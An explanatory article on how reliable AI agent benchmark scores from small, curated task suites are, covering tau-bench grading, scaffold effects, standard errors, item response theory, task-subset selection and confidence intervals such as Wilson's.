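# How reliable are agent evaluations built on small, curated task suites?

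## What a score on a small set of agent tasks measures

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it take actions, such as searching a database, editing files or booking a flight. The usual way to evaluate an agent is to give it a set of tasks, check each result automatically, and report the percentage it got right. Many of these sets contain only thirty to a few hundred tasks, whereas a test for a language model that only answers questions can have thousands of items. Developers still quote the percentages when they release a new model, and readers take them to show what the agent can do.

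How much weight such a number can bear depends on how it came about, so it helps to begin with a single task.

### One task, from instruction to verdict

A *task* is one problem with a defined starting point and a criterion for success. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In the first airline task, a customer named Mia Li wants to fly one way from New York to Seattle on May 20, in economy, leaving no earlier than 11 a.m. Li prefers a direct flight but accepts one stop, wants the cheapest option, has three bags and declines insurance. Li hopes to pay with two travel certificates. If the airline takes only one, Li wants to use the larger one and put the rest on a particular credit card.

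A second language model plays the customer, Mia Li, and only that model receives this instruction. The agent has a policy document, a set of database tools, and the customer's messages.

In the successful run that the paper prints, the agent (built on OpenAI's GPT-4o) got Li's user ID and looked up the profile. A search for direct flights returned two, leaving at 1 and 6 a.m., both too early. A second search returned four one-stop routes. Two left after 11 a.m., one costing $255 in total and the other $261, and Li chose the cheaper one. Airline policy allows one certificate per reservation, so the agent proposed charging $250 to the larger certificate and $5 to the card. Li agreed, and the agent called the booking tool.

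The *grader* is whatever test, script, model or person decides whether the attempt succeeded. Here it is a script. Alongside the instruction, Yao and colleagues stored the one booking that satisfies both Li's wishes and the airline's rules, including the flight numbers, how the payment is split and the number of bags to charge for (none, since Li is a gold member). The script compares the database at the end of the conversation with the database this booking would produce. If a customer needs specific information, the script also searches the agent's messages for it. The attempt scores 1 if everything matches and 0 otherwise.

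That is *exact-match scoring*, and it gives no partial credit. Booking the $261 route or adding a fee for one of the bags would have scored 0, the same as booking nothing. What the agent says it did doesn't affect the database check. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a developer guide from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, also separates an agent's claim that it booked a flight from the outcome, which is whether the reservation exists.

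A *run* is one attempt by an agent at one task. A second run of Mia Li's task could go differently, because the model playing the customer words its messages partly at random.

A *suite* is a collection of tasks that evaluators score together, and the *pass rate* (papers usually call it accuracy) is the average of the verdicts. If *x*ᵢ is the verdict on task *i*, then on *n* tasks

*p* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ) / *n*.

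When evaluators run each task several times, *x*ᵢ is the share of that task's runs that succeeded. Yao and colleagues used at least three runs per task for their main results, and GPT-4o's pass rate on the airline tasks was 35.2%. A single run of each of the 50 tasks could not produce that figure, because the score would have to be a multiple of 2%.

### Whose score it is

GPT-4o needed separate software, called the *scaffold*, to book the flight. The scaffold supplied the policy document, turned the model's output into database calls, returned the results, and ended the attempt if it reached 30 actions. An *agent* is the model and scaffold together, so the pass rate measures their combined performance.

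The choice of scaffold can affect an agent's score. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine suites, for a total of 21,730 runs, and tested the same model in more than one scaffold on some suites. On CORE-Bench Hard, where the task is to reproduce a research paper's results from its code, a purpose-built scaffold beat a general one in 9 of 12 comparisons. The same was true in 11 of 12 comparisons on a set of software-repair tasks. On a suite of web-browsing tasks, Anthropic's models did better in one scaffold and OpenAI's in another, so which company's models scored higher could depend on the scaffold the tester chose.

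Published results rarely control for the scaffold. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found only two of their nine suites on which anyone had tested four or more of the leaderboard's models in the same scaffold. A ranking that lists models by name is therefore often comparing agents, which combine a model with a scaffold.

### Kinds of suite, and their sizes

A suite is *curated* if people picked or filtered its tasks by hand rather than drawing them at random from a defined population. A suite is *author-built* if its creators use it to evaluate their own agent or method. A *standard benchmark* is a public suite that many groups use and that was not made for the agent under test.

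These labels overlap. τ-bench is both a standard benchmark and a curated one, since its authors wrote and revised the tasks one by one. Suites inside companies are usually author-built. Anthropic describes how Descript built the tests for its video-editing agent around three demands: "don't break things, do what I asked, and do it well".

Standard agent benchmarks are not large. The task counts below come from *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026), which reanalysed the leaderboard's data. The costs, from *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026), are the model fees testers paid for one agent to attempt every task once. Ndzomga left out two of the suites.

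| Suite | What one task involves | Tasks | Median cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | Multi-step help on the web | 33 | – | – |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing a computational paper | 45 | $66 | $510 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixing a reported software fault | 50 | $163 | $1,600 |
| τ-bench Airline | Serving an airline customer | 50 | $22 | $180 |
| SciCode | Programming a scientific algorithm | 65 | $67 | $625 |
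| ScienceAgentBench | Analysing and plotting data | 102 | – | – |
| GAIA | Answering questions by web search and reasoning | 165 | $140 | $2,829 |
| Online-Mind2Web | Operating live websites | 300 | $276 | $1,610 |
| USACO | Solving competitive programming problems | 307 | $56 | $276 |

For four of these (AssistantBench, SciCode, GAIA and SWE-bench Verified Mini) the leaderboard uses only part of a larger set.

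### Why suites stay small

These suites are small partly because writing the tasks takes expert labour. Mia Li's task works only if exactly one booking is right. To ensure this, Yao and colleagues wrote an instruction, ran an agent on it, read the transcript for ambiguities, and rewrote the instruction until they found none. They ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and rechecked those with little or no success. They chose to "trade off quantity for quality". Even so, when they later examined 40 failed retail runs, 4 of the failures came from a typo or an ambiguity in the instruction.

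Suites from 2026 have not grown much, and their makers seem to throw away more than they keep:

- *CoworkerBench* (2026), a suite of office work, began with 3,354 candidate tasks. An automatic filter passed 510 of them to the researchers, who spent at least two weeks revising the most promising and kept 100, each on the votes of two people.
- For *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one expert attacked each candidate task and a senior colleague ruled on the objections, often over two or three rounds. Only 45% survived.
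- *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) drew on more than 50 industry experts, who wrote tasks from their own jobs. A reviewing agent ran each task from start to finish, two human reviewers both had to accept it, and 120 tasks came through.

Writing the grader takes as much care as writing the task. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a suite of 108 desktop computer tasks, gives the example of a request for the shortest walking route. A script that checks only the waypoints would pass an agent that returned a driving route. The median task in the suite takes a person about 1.6 hours, compared with roughly two minutes in the first version, so trying out a draft task is now slow.

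Agent evaluations are also expensive to run. An agent may use hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge) in a single run, and Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on their 21,730 runs. They skipped one expensive model on Online-Mind2Web because they expected it to cost around $20,000. Before they spread the work over hundreds of machines, a single suite could take weeks. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the price of the same exercise with eight runs per task at roughly $320,000. Token prices change quickly, so these dollar amounts will become outdated, but a suite with ten times the tasks will still cost about ten times as much to run.

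### The standard error of a pass rate

Suppose an agent passes 30 tasks out of 50. The pass rate is 60%, but a different 50 tasks of the same kind would probably not have produced exactly 30 passes. The *standard error* measures the typical size of that discrepancy. Treat each verdict as the toss of a weighted coin that gives 1 with probability *p*. A single toss has variance *p*(1 − *p*), the average of *n* independent tosses has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and taking the square root returns the answer to the units of the score:

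SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.069.

The score is 60% with a standard error of 6.9 percentage points. By the usual rule of thumb of two standard errors either way, the data are consistent with a true rate from about 46% to 74%, though there are better intervals for samples this small. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. A score of 60% would have a standard error of 8.5 points on the 33 tasks of AssistantBench and 2.8 points on the 300 of Online-Mind2Web.

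### These tasks, or tasks like these

The formula assumes that the 50 tasks are a random draw from some larger set, the *task population*, though reports of scores often leave this unstated. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), names two quantities a pass rate might estimate. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the fixed set of questions in the suite. *Generalized accuracy* is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The simple standard error suits generalized accuracy. It is too large for benchmark accuracy because it includes variation from sampling tasks, and the suite's tasks are fixed. NIST adds that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

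An example from Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, makes the gap concrete. Imagine a population in which three quarters of the tasks are hard for the agent, which succeeds on them 20% of the time, and one quarter are easy, with 80% success. The agent's overall rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 35%. If an evaluator draws *n* tasks and runs each one *N* times, their formula for the variance of the score is

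(*τ*² + *w*/*N*) / *n*.

Here *τ*² is the variance of the success probabilities across tasks (0.0675 in this example), and *w* is the average variance of a single run on a given task (0.16). With one run per task, the two add up to 0.2275, which equals 0.35 × 0.65, the numerator of the simple formula. With 50 tasks, the standard error is 6.7 points.

For a score meant to describe only those 50 tasks, *τ*² can be dropped and the error is 5.7 points. All of it comes from *run-to-run variation*, so more runs can shrink it towards zero. An estimate for the whole population of tasks also has *task-sampling error*, which stays at 3.7 points however many runs are added and can be reduced only by adding tasks.

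The tasks in a curated suite are also not drawn at random from any population. Milletarì and Kundu treat random drawing as a modelling assumption and warn that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix. In their example, a suite with equal numbers of hard and easy tasks would give the same agent 50% instead of 35%. It can also be hard to say what population a suite represents. Each of the 100 tasks in *CoworkerBench* was failed at least once by at least one of up to four models during the suite's construction, and 46 were failed by all four. A pass rate on this suite therefore measures how well an agent does on office tasks that recent models had trouble with, not the share of office work it can do.

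### Levels, rankings, and whether the score means anything

A score on a task suite can support a claim about an agent's *level*, such as "the agent completes 60% of such tasks", or about its *ranking*, such as "this agent is better than that one". Errors in the level don't always change the ranking. If the tasks in a suite are all a bit too easy, every agent's score is too high, but the order may well be right. Ndzomga tried to predict full results on eight suites from a fraction of the tasks and found that the predicted order of the agents was much more reliable than their predicted scores. Hardy and colleagues also found scores substantially less reliable than rankings on all nine suites they studied, although their results depended heavily on whether they were ranking models or whole agents. A buyer choosing between two products may need only the ranking, but applying a safety rule that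 takes effect when an agent can do some fixed share of dangerous tasks requires knowing the level.

Both kinds of claim need *reliability*, which means the score or the order should stay much the same if someone repeats the evaluation under other acceptable conditions, such as different tasks or fresh runs. *Validity* is how far the score reflects the ability people say it measures. A score can be reliable without being valid. Hugging Face, citing the paper by Kapoor and colleagues, reports that a program that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks as first written, more than the 35.2% scored by GPT-4o, the best model in the original τ-bench paper. This is probably because airline policy sometimes requires the agent to refuse a request, in which case the correct final database is the unchanged one. The program would get 38% on every repetition, so its score is perfectly repeatable,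 but it doesn't measure skill at customer service. More runs or a smaller standard error would not have exposed this problem.

People who work on agent evaluation disagree about how much the small size of a suite matters. Anthropic tells developers that 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures are a great start, because early changes to an agent have effects large enough to show up on a few tasks. Others think such suites are too small to support the claims people base on them. They can cite Milletarì and Kundu, who warn that scores reported without their uncertainty cannot show whether a lead of a few points is real or noise. Hardy and colleagues think the number of tasks is often not the main problem, because even unlimited similar tasks would not remove the uncertainty that comes from testing models in only two or three scaffolds.

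## The case that a few well-chosen tasks are enough

Anthropic's January 2026 advice to start with 20 to 50 tasks is for teams that put off testing their agents because they think a proper test needs hundreds. Teams can draw their first tasks from the checks developers do by hand before a release, the bug tracker and the support queue. Failures that hurt users most should go in first.

### Early changes have large effects

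So few tasks can be enough because an agent early in development usually has a serious flaw, and fixing it raises the score a lot. Anthropic's engineers had made the same argument in June 2025 in *How we built our multi-agent research system*. They started with about 20 queries that represented real use, and their example is a small prompt change that might raise the success rate from 30% to 80%.

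The arithmetic supports them. If two versions of an agent each attempt *n* tasks and pass at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*).

On 20 tasks, going from 30% to 80% means going from 6 passes to 16. The standard error is 13.6 points, so the improvement is about 3.7 standard errors. On 30 tasks, a rise from 30% to 70% is about 3.4 standard errors. Luck would very rarely produce a gap that size. (The formula treats the two scores as independent. Both versions normally attempt the same tasks, and comparing them task by task is usually more sensitive.)

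A rise of 3 points on the same 30 tasks is about a quarter of a standard error. With one run per task, the score couldn't rise by 3 points, because each task is worth 3.3.

Anthropic acknowledges that more mature agents may need larger and more difficult suites to detect smaller effects, and it presents a short list of tasks as a low-effort way to start. People who think these suites are too small mainly object that detecting a small difference requires more tasks than the suites contain.

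Small suites are also good at catching breakage. Anthropic separates tests of new abilities from *regression* tests, which check that an agent can still do what it used to. An agent should pass regression tests nearly every time. If it has a 98% chance of passing each of 30 such tasks, it will fail four or more in one sweep by chance only about three times in a thousand, so a score of 26 out of 30 means something has probably broken.

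### Why some tasks say more than others

Anthropic wants the suites for mature agents to be harder as well as larger. The reason for "harder" comes from *item response theory*, the statistics behind standardised exams such as the SAT. The simplest version gives each agent a number for its ability, *θ*, and each task a number for its difficulty, *b*, on the same scale. As Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation*, write it for software agents, the probability that the agent passes the task is

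*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ* − *b*))).

When an agent's ability equals a task's difficulty, the agent passes half the time. Its probability of passing rises towards 1 on easier tasks and falls towards 0 on harder ones.

*CWE-bench* (2026), a suite of 250 software-security tasks, ran every agent on every task four times and fitted this model to the results. On the task of median difficulty, the model predicts success rates of 77%, 61% and 42% for three tiers of agents, so the top and bottom tiers are 35 points apart. On a task four units easier, it predicts 99.5% for the top tier and 97.5% for the bottom tier. Nearly every run of that task passes, so the evaluator pays for runs that give almost no information about which agent is better. A task that nearly every agent fails has the same problem.

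Statisticians measure this with *Fisher information*, which in this model is *p*(1 − *p*) for one run of a task that the agent passes with probability *p*. It is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and 0.0475 when *p* is 95%, so 19 tasks at 50% measure an agent's ability as precisely as 100 tasks at 95%. If the model is right, the number of tasks in a suite is a poor guide to how much people can learn about an agent from it.

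The model is crude because it gives each agent a single ability and allows no special strengths, but it seems to fit agents fairly well. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) tests it on a large table of agents and tasks. When one success and one failure are drawn at random from the results used to fit the model, it gives the success the higher probability about 94% of the time. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) splits ability into one part for the language model and another for the scaffold, and this version predicts results about as well as one that gives each agent its own ability.

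"Difficulty" here only means that agents tend to fail, so a task that is impossible or has an over-strict grader looks very hard.

Adding tasks can also bring diminishing returns. *Enough is enough*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that precision grows in proportion to the number of questions only if ability alone explains why results on different questions are correlated. Real questions overlap in other ways. For example, two repairs to the same piece of software may depend on the same background knowledge, so the second adds less information than the first.

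### From language models to agents

Researchers first used these ideas to shrink tests for language models that only answer questions, with no scaffold. In *Anchor Points*, Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2023) found many pairs of examples where models that are more confident in the right answer to one also tend to be more confident in the right answer to the other, so running both is redundant. They grouped examples that behave alike, kept one "anchor point" from each group and weighted it by the size of the group. With 1 to 30 examples, they ranked 87 combinations of model and prompt more accurately than random samples of the same size, though they wrote that they "do not aim to replace large benchmarks".

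In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) used item response theory. They ran a new model on 100 chosen questions, estimated its ability from the answers, and used that estimate to predict its results on the rest. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of 14,000 questions, the estimated score was within about 2 points of the full score on average.

Agent suites are harder to shrink. A suite may have only 50 tasks to begin with, and a subset that works for today's scaffolds may not work for the next one.

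### The mid-difficulty filter

Ndzomga studied this question in March 2026, using task-by-task results from eight suites, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. Seven suites came from the leaderboard run by Kapoor and colleagues. The eighth was Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks that agents carry out on the command line. The Terminal-Bench results covered 101 agents.

The rule is to keep only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents passed. Ndzomga chose this band in advance as a compromise. Fisher information stays above half its maximum for pass rates from about 15% to 85%, but a band that wide would save less money.

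To test the rule, Ndzomga removed an agent from the data, chose tasks using the other agents' results, and checked whether the removed agent's score on those tasks ranked it correctly. Ndzomga also ran harder tests, either removing every agent that used a particular scaffold or choosing tasks using only agents submitted before the one under test. The measure is *rank correlation* (Spearman's *ρ*), which is 1 if the subset and the full suite put the agents in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The table shows averages over the different tests, alongside results for random subsets of the same size.

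| Suite | All tasks | Tasks kept | Rank correlation, filter | Random subsets, average | Random subsets, worst draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 39 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| GAIA | 165 | 82 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 28 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| USACO | 307 | 93 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 21 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 95 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
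| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 15 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| SciCode | 65 | 4 | 0.74 | 0.36 | −0.19 |

Excluding SciCode, the filter cut the number of tasks by 63%, from 1,006 to 373, with reductions of 44% to 70% on individual suites. For an agent of median cost, running only the filtered tasks would save about $10 on the airline tasks and $189 on Online-Mind2Web.

Random subsets did nearly as well on average for several suites, but an evaluator draws only one subset, and a bad draw can put the agents in the wrong order. The filter's lowest correlation on these seven suites was about 0.87. It seems to work mainly because of the tasks it excludes. Subsets of the hardest tasks had an average correlation of only 0.64, because most agents fail nearly all of them. Subsets of the easiest tasks reached 0.89, mostly on suites where the easiest tasks were also the mid-difficulty ones.

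Some of this agreement is automatic, because the full score includes the results on the kept tasks from the same runs. On GAIA, those tasks make up half of the full score. A fresh run of the whole suite would probably agree with the subset somewhat less.

### The order survives better than the level

Ndzomga's predictions of full scores, which proved less reliable than the predicted order, came from a regression fitted to earlier agents. The measure here is *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving every agent the average score. These figures use whichever selection method did best on each suite, so they are on the generous side:

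| Agents under test | Rank correlation | *R*² |
|---|---|---|
| One agent left out | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Agents submitted later | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Agents with an unfamiliar scaffold | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| A random fifth of agents left out | 0.90 | 0.54 |

The gap between *R*² and rank correlation could be even wider on individual suites. On Online-Mind2Web with an unfamiliar scaffold, *R*² fell below zero, but the rank correlation was still above 0.90.

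Ndzomga explains this by treating an agent's full score as roughly *α* times its subset score plus a constant *β*. A new scaffold may change both *α* and *β*, which makes score predictions based on the old values unreliable. The agents' ranking stays the same as long as *α* is positive and the leftover errors are smaller than the gaps between agents. Ndzomga also argues that rankings are more defensible to report than scores, because even the full score is a distorted measure of ability.

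A raw score on mid-difficulty tasks is a particularly bad estimate of an agent's score on the full suite. Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) found this in *Evaluating More with Less* when they adapted the filter to select the fifth of a suite with past pass rates closest to 50%. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software-repair tasks, the subset's pass rate differed from the full-suite rate by 12.6 points for the median agent, compared with 3.3 points for random subsets. The typical agent fails about 27% of the whole suite but about 40% of the mid-difficulty tasks, so the subset makes it look worse than it is. On the harder SWE-Bench Pro, the subset makes the typical agent look better, because it fails 73% of the full suite but only about 52% of the subset. Ndzomga had warned against treating raw subset scores as full-suite scores, so this result confirms the warning more than it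 refutes the method.

Asgari and colleagues estimated agents' scores more accurately by spreading the tasks across categories such as the software project and the length of the description. This cut the median error on SWE-bench Verified to 1.8 points without using past results. It was the most accurate method on five of their ten suites, but on USACO it was much worse than random choice, with an error of 13.8 points against 4.2.

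Duan and colleagues accurately estimated both the ranking of agents and their scores from a tenth of the tasks, on four versions of SWE-bench. They used records of how earlier agents had worked through each task, and they included easy, medium and hard tasks. The average error was about 4 points and the rank correlation was 0.97. When they took the most informative tasks instead, the error rose to about 18 points, but the rank correlation fell only to 0.94.

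A tenth of SWE-bench Verified is 50 tasks, the top of Anthropic's range. With selected tasks, Duan and colleagues' error at that size was 4.3 points, while Asgari and colleagues' random samples of 50 from the same suite had a median error of 5.0. The comparison is rough because the two groups studied different agents, but careful selection doesn't seem to reduce the error much when the goal is to estimate an agent's absolute score.

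A small subset of tasks may rank agents nearly as well as the full suite, provided it covers the same dimensions. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) offers a fixed "Lite" set of 40 tasks, five for each dimension of its full suite. The Lite set needs 17% of the runs and, among 25 entries, puts about 97% of pairs in the same order as the full suite. Any balanced subset of that size kept most of the order. Choosing the tasks carefully mainly reduced the error in the score.

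### Tasks that someone has read

The other argument for small suites is that an evaluator may learn more from fifty tasks that someone has read and checked than from thousands that nobody has. Anthropic's standard is that two experts in the field, working separately, should reach the same verdict on whether a run passed. Each task should come with a known solution that passes the grader, which proves the task is possible. If a leading model fails a task in all of many attempts, Anthropic first suspects that the task is broken.

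Developers also need to review the suite as a whole. When Anthropic's staff tested web search in Claude, they included questions that needed a search and questions the model should answer from memory. With only the first kind, they might have ended up with an agent that searched for almost everything.

Checking a suite's tasks and grader can change a score by more than any plausible sampling error. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench. An Anthropic researcher then found ambiguous instructions, tasks whose results nobody could reproduce exactly, and a grader that rejected correct answers for being rounded. After repairs and a switch to a less restrictive scaffold, the score rose to 95%. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the rise came from the scaffold, but adding a thousand tasks with the same faults would not have corrected the original score.

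A small suite of checked tasks can measure an agent's success rate more accurately than a large suite with many faulty tasks. Suppose an agent can do 60% of some kind of work, and a suite of 1,000 unchecked tasks wrongly rejects correct work on a fifth of them. The agent will score about 48%, with a misleadingly small standard error of 1.6 points. Fifty sound tasks have a standard error of 6.9 points, but their scores center on the correct 60%, so they are likely to give a closer estimate. If only 5% of the tasks in the large suite are faulty, its score is off by about 3 points, and it is clearly more accurate than the small one. The two are about equally accurate when one in nine of the large suite's tasks is faulty. If the faults affected every agent equally, though, the large suite would rank agents better regardless of how many tasks were faulty.

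So the quality argument holds only if the large suite has a fairly high rate of faults and someone has checked the small one. The hard version of CORE-Bench was easy to check because it has only 45 tasks, but that didn't lead anyone to check it.

Reading outputs also shows how the agent fails, which a pass rate can't. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide that grew out of a course for more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, recommends spending half an hour reading 20 to 50 outputs after every significant change. For a first thorough review, it recommends that a person annotate at least 30 records of the system at work before letting an AI suggest problems, and then continue, usually past 100, until new records show no new kinds of failure.

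Small samples are more useful for finding failures than for measurement. A problem that affects one run in ten has a 96% chance of appearing in 30 independent runs, but one that affects one run in a hundred has only a 26% chance, so a short review finds the common failures and misses most of the rare ones. hamel.dev also recommends basing the size of a suite that a team runs repeatedly on coverage. The suite should cover every important workflow and known failure, and such suites often grow to 100 examples or more.

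### What the supporters concede

The research on subsets can't show whether the first 30 tasks a team writes are reliable. Every subset in it was drawn from a larger existing suite, and the mid-difficulty filter also requires a record of which agents passed which tasks. Ndzomga estimates that five to ten agents must attempt the full suite before the filter is usable, and about fifteen before it is stable. A team with a new product has neither the suite nor the record, and choosing tasks by hand can bias the score in ways these experiments don't test.

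The filter also needs enough tasks of medium difficulty. The method failed on SciCode, which had only four. Ndzomga proposes widening the band to 25–75%, then to 15–85%, and abandoning the method if too few tasks still qualify.

Even where the method works, it only ranks agents. Ndzomga tells people who run leaderboards to "report rankings, not absolute scores" and says the method is inappropriate for claims about absolute capability. In the test with unfamiliar scaffolds, even the best selection methods put about one in ten pairs of agents in the wrong order. Those are presumably pairs with similar scores, which are often the ones a buyer is choosing between.

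The most important concession for new models is that a task half of last year's agents passed may be trivial for this year's best agent, and so provide little information about the agent people most want to measure. Ndzomga therefore recommends a full run after any large jump in capability. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, found the same weakness when testing language models without scaffolds. They compared 11 ways of predicting a full score from a subset, on 19 benchmarks. Taking a random sample and using regression to predict the remaining results beat most of the more elaborate methods, but all of them did markedly worse on models stronger than the ones they had been fitted to. On those stronger models, few could beat the plain average of a random sample.

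## The case that small suites cannot support the claims made from them

Critics argue that many published claims are about small differences, and supporters of small suites concede that detecting these takes more tasks. When a new agent beats the previous best by two or three points, readers take it to be better, although another fifty tasks of the same kind might have reversed the order.

### Miller's error bars

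Most later work on the subject starts from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) by Evan Miller of Anthropic, a company that also advises developers to begin with 20 to 50 tasks. Miller treats an evaluation as an experiment on a random sample of questions from a much larger, unseen set. He recommends that researchers report the number of questions and the standard error next to every score. Readers can then calculate a *95% confidence interval*, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If researchers repeated the evaluation many times with fresh questions, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate.

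Miller's example compares two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on 5,000 mathematics problems. Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on 164 programming problems, and by 2.7 points on 250 school mathematics problems that each appear in ten languages. Dreadnought therefore wins two of the three comparisons, but only Galleon's lead is hard to attribute to luck. The 95% interval for Galleon's lead runs from 1.2 to 3.8 points, while the intervals for both of Dreadnought's leads include zero.

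### Tasks that resemble each other

The simple standard error assumes that each task is a separate draw. Many suites contain groups of related tasks, such as several questions about one passage or several repairs to one piece of software. Miller recommends a *clustered standard error* for these:

SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*x*ᵢ − *p*)(*x*ⱼ − *p*)).

The sum runs over every ordered pair of different tasks *i* and *j* in the same group. If an agent tends to pass or fail whole groups, most of these products are positive and the error grows. If results within a group are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the simple formula is about right.

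If a suite has 50 tasks in ten groups of five, and an agent always passes all or none of the tasks in a group, the suite provides only as much information as ten independent tasks. A score of 60% then has a standard error of 15.5 percentage points, compared with 6.9 under the simple formula, which treats all 50 tasks as independent.

Real data fall between the extremes. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error three times the simple one. On RACE-H, another reading test, the clustered standard error was only 10% larger than the simple one.

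*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) provides the best measurements for agents. The 500 repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 software projects. Qiu took the public results of 129 agents and repeatedly drew samples of 40 tasks. When the samples were random, an agent's score varied with a standard deviation of 7.1 points. When all 40 tasks came from two projects, the standard deviation was 9.0 points, so those 40 tasks measured the score about as precisely as 26 random ones would.

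That is a fairly mild penalty. A textbook approximation multiplies the standard error by

√(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*),

where *m* is the number of tasks per group and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same group. For a typical agent on SWE-bench Verified, *ρ* is only about 0.03 or 0.04. It was 0.74 for one language model on a set of mathematics problems generated from templates. There, 100 problems from ten templates gave a standard deviation of 9.2 points, compared with 2.7 points for 100 problems from 100 templates. Rewording a few seed tasks to make a suite look bigger therefore adds very little.

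Clustered standard errors also work badly when there are only a few groups, because those few groups are all there is to estimate the variation between groups. Qiu tried a method similar to Miller's that resamples whole projects. With tasks from two projects, its 95% intervals contained the agent's full-suite score only 53% of the time, and with one project they never did. Qiu got 94% to 95% by taking *ρ* from earlier agents' results on the same suite. A team that builds a new suite has no earlier results on it, so it can't use this method at first.

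### Where the textbook interval fails

The 1.96 in Miller's interval comes from the *central limit theorem*, by which the average of many independent results closely follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't use the CLT in LLM evals*, accept this approximation for benchmarks with thousands of questions but argue that it fails below a few hundred, usually by making the intervals too narrow.

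The problem is easiest to see with a perfect score. If an agent passes all 20 tasks, *p*(1 − *p*) is zero, so the standard error is zero too. The textbook interval then runs from 100% to 100%, even though 20 tasks cannot prove that the agent never fails. Bowyer and colleagues found intervals like this on a real 20-question test in which models spell out strings by calling 26 tools, one for each letter. Other intervals on the same test extended below 0% or above 100%.

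To see how common the failures are, they ran a simulation with 100 true success rates drawn at random between 0 and 100%. For each rate they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 sets in all. They then measured the *coverage* of each kind of interval, which is the share of intervals that contain the true rate. For a 95% interval, it should be 95%. The textbook intervals fell well short on the smaller sets and approached the target only as the sets grew. Intervals from the *bootstrap*, which resamples the observed results, also did badly.

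Bowyer and colleagues plot coverage averaged over all the true rates. Calculating it exactly for single cases shows how much it depends on the rate:

| Tasks | True pass rate | Coverage of the textbook 95% interval | Coverage of the Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 90% | 81% | 97% |
| 50 | 60% | 94% | 94% |
| 100 | 95% | 88% | 97% |

A textbook confidence interval is too narrow for an agent that passes nearly all of its tasks, even on a suite of 100, although it is fine on 50 tasks for an agent that passes a little over half. This problem matters most for regression suites and for benchmarks that the best agents have almost solved.

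The *Wilson interval*, one of the two kinds that Bowyer and colleagues prefer, fixes the problem with a small change. The textbook method works out the standard error from the observed score. Wilson's method goes through every possible true rate *θ*, works out the standard error that this *θ* would imply, and keeps *θ* if the observed score is within 1.96 of those standard errors. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives

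(*p* + *z*²/2*n*) / (1 + *z*²/*n*) ± *z* / (1 + *z*²/*n*) × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²),

with *z* = 1.96. The interval is centred slightly closer to 50% than the score is, and it can't extend past 0% or 100%.

For 30 passes out of 50, the Wilson interval is centred on 59.3% with a margin of 13.1 points, so it runs from about 46% to 72%. The textbook interval is nearly the same, at 46% to 74%. For 20 passes out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from about 84% to 100%. An agent that fails one task in ten on average would still pass all 20 about one time in eight.

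The other method is Bayesian. It starts by treating every true pass rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the results. After *S* passes in *n* tasks, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *n* − *S*), and the interval is its middle 95%. This gives about 46% to 72% for 30 passes out of 50, and 84% to 99.9% for 20 out of 20.

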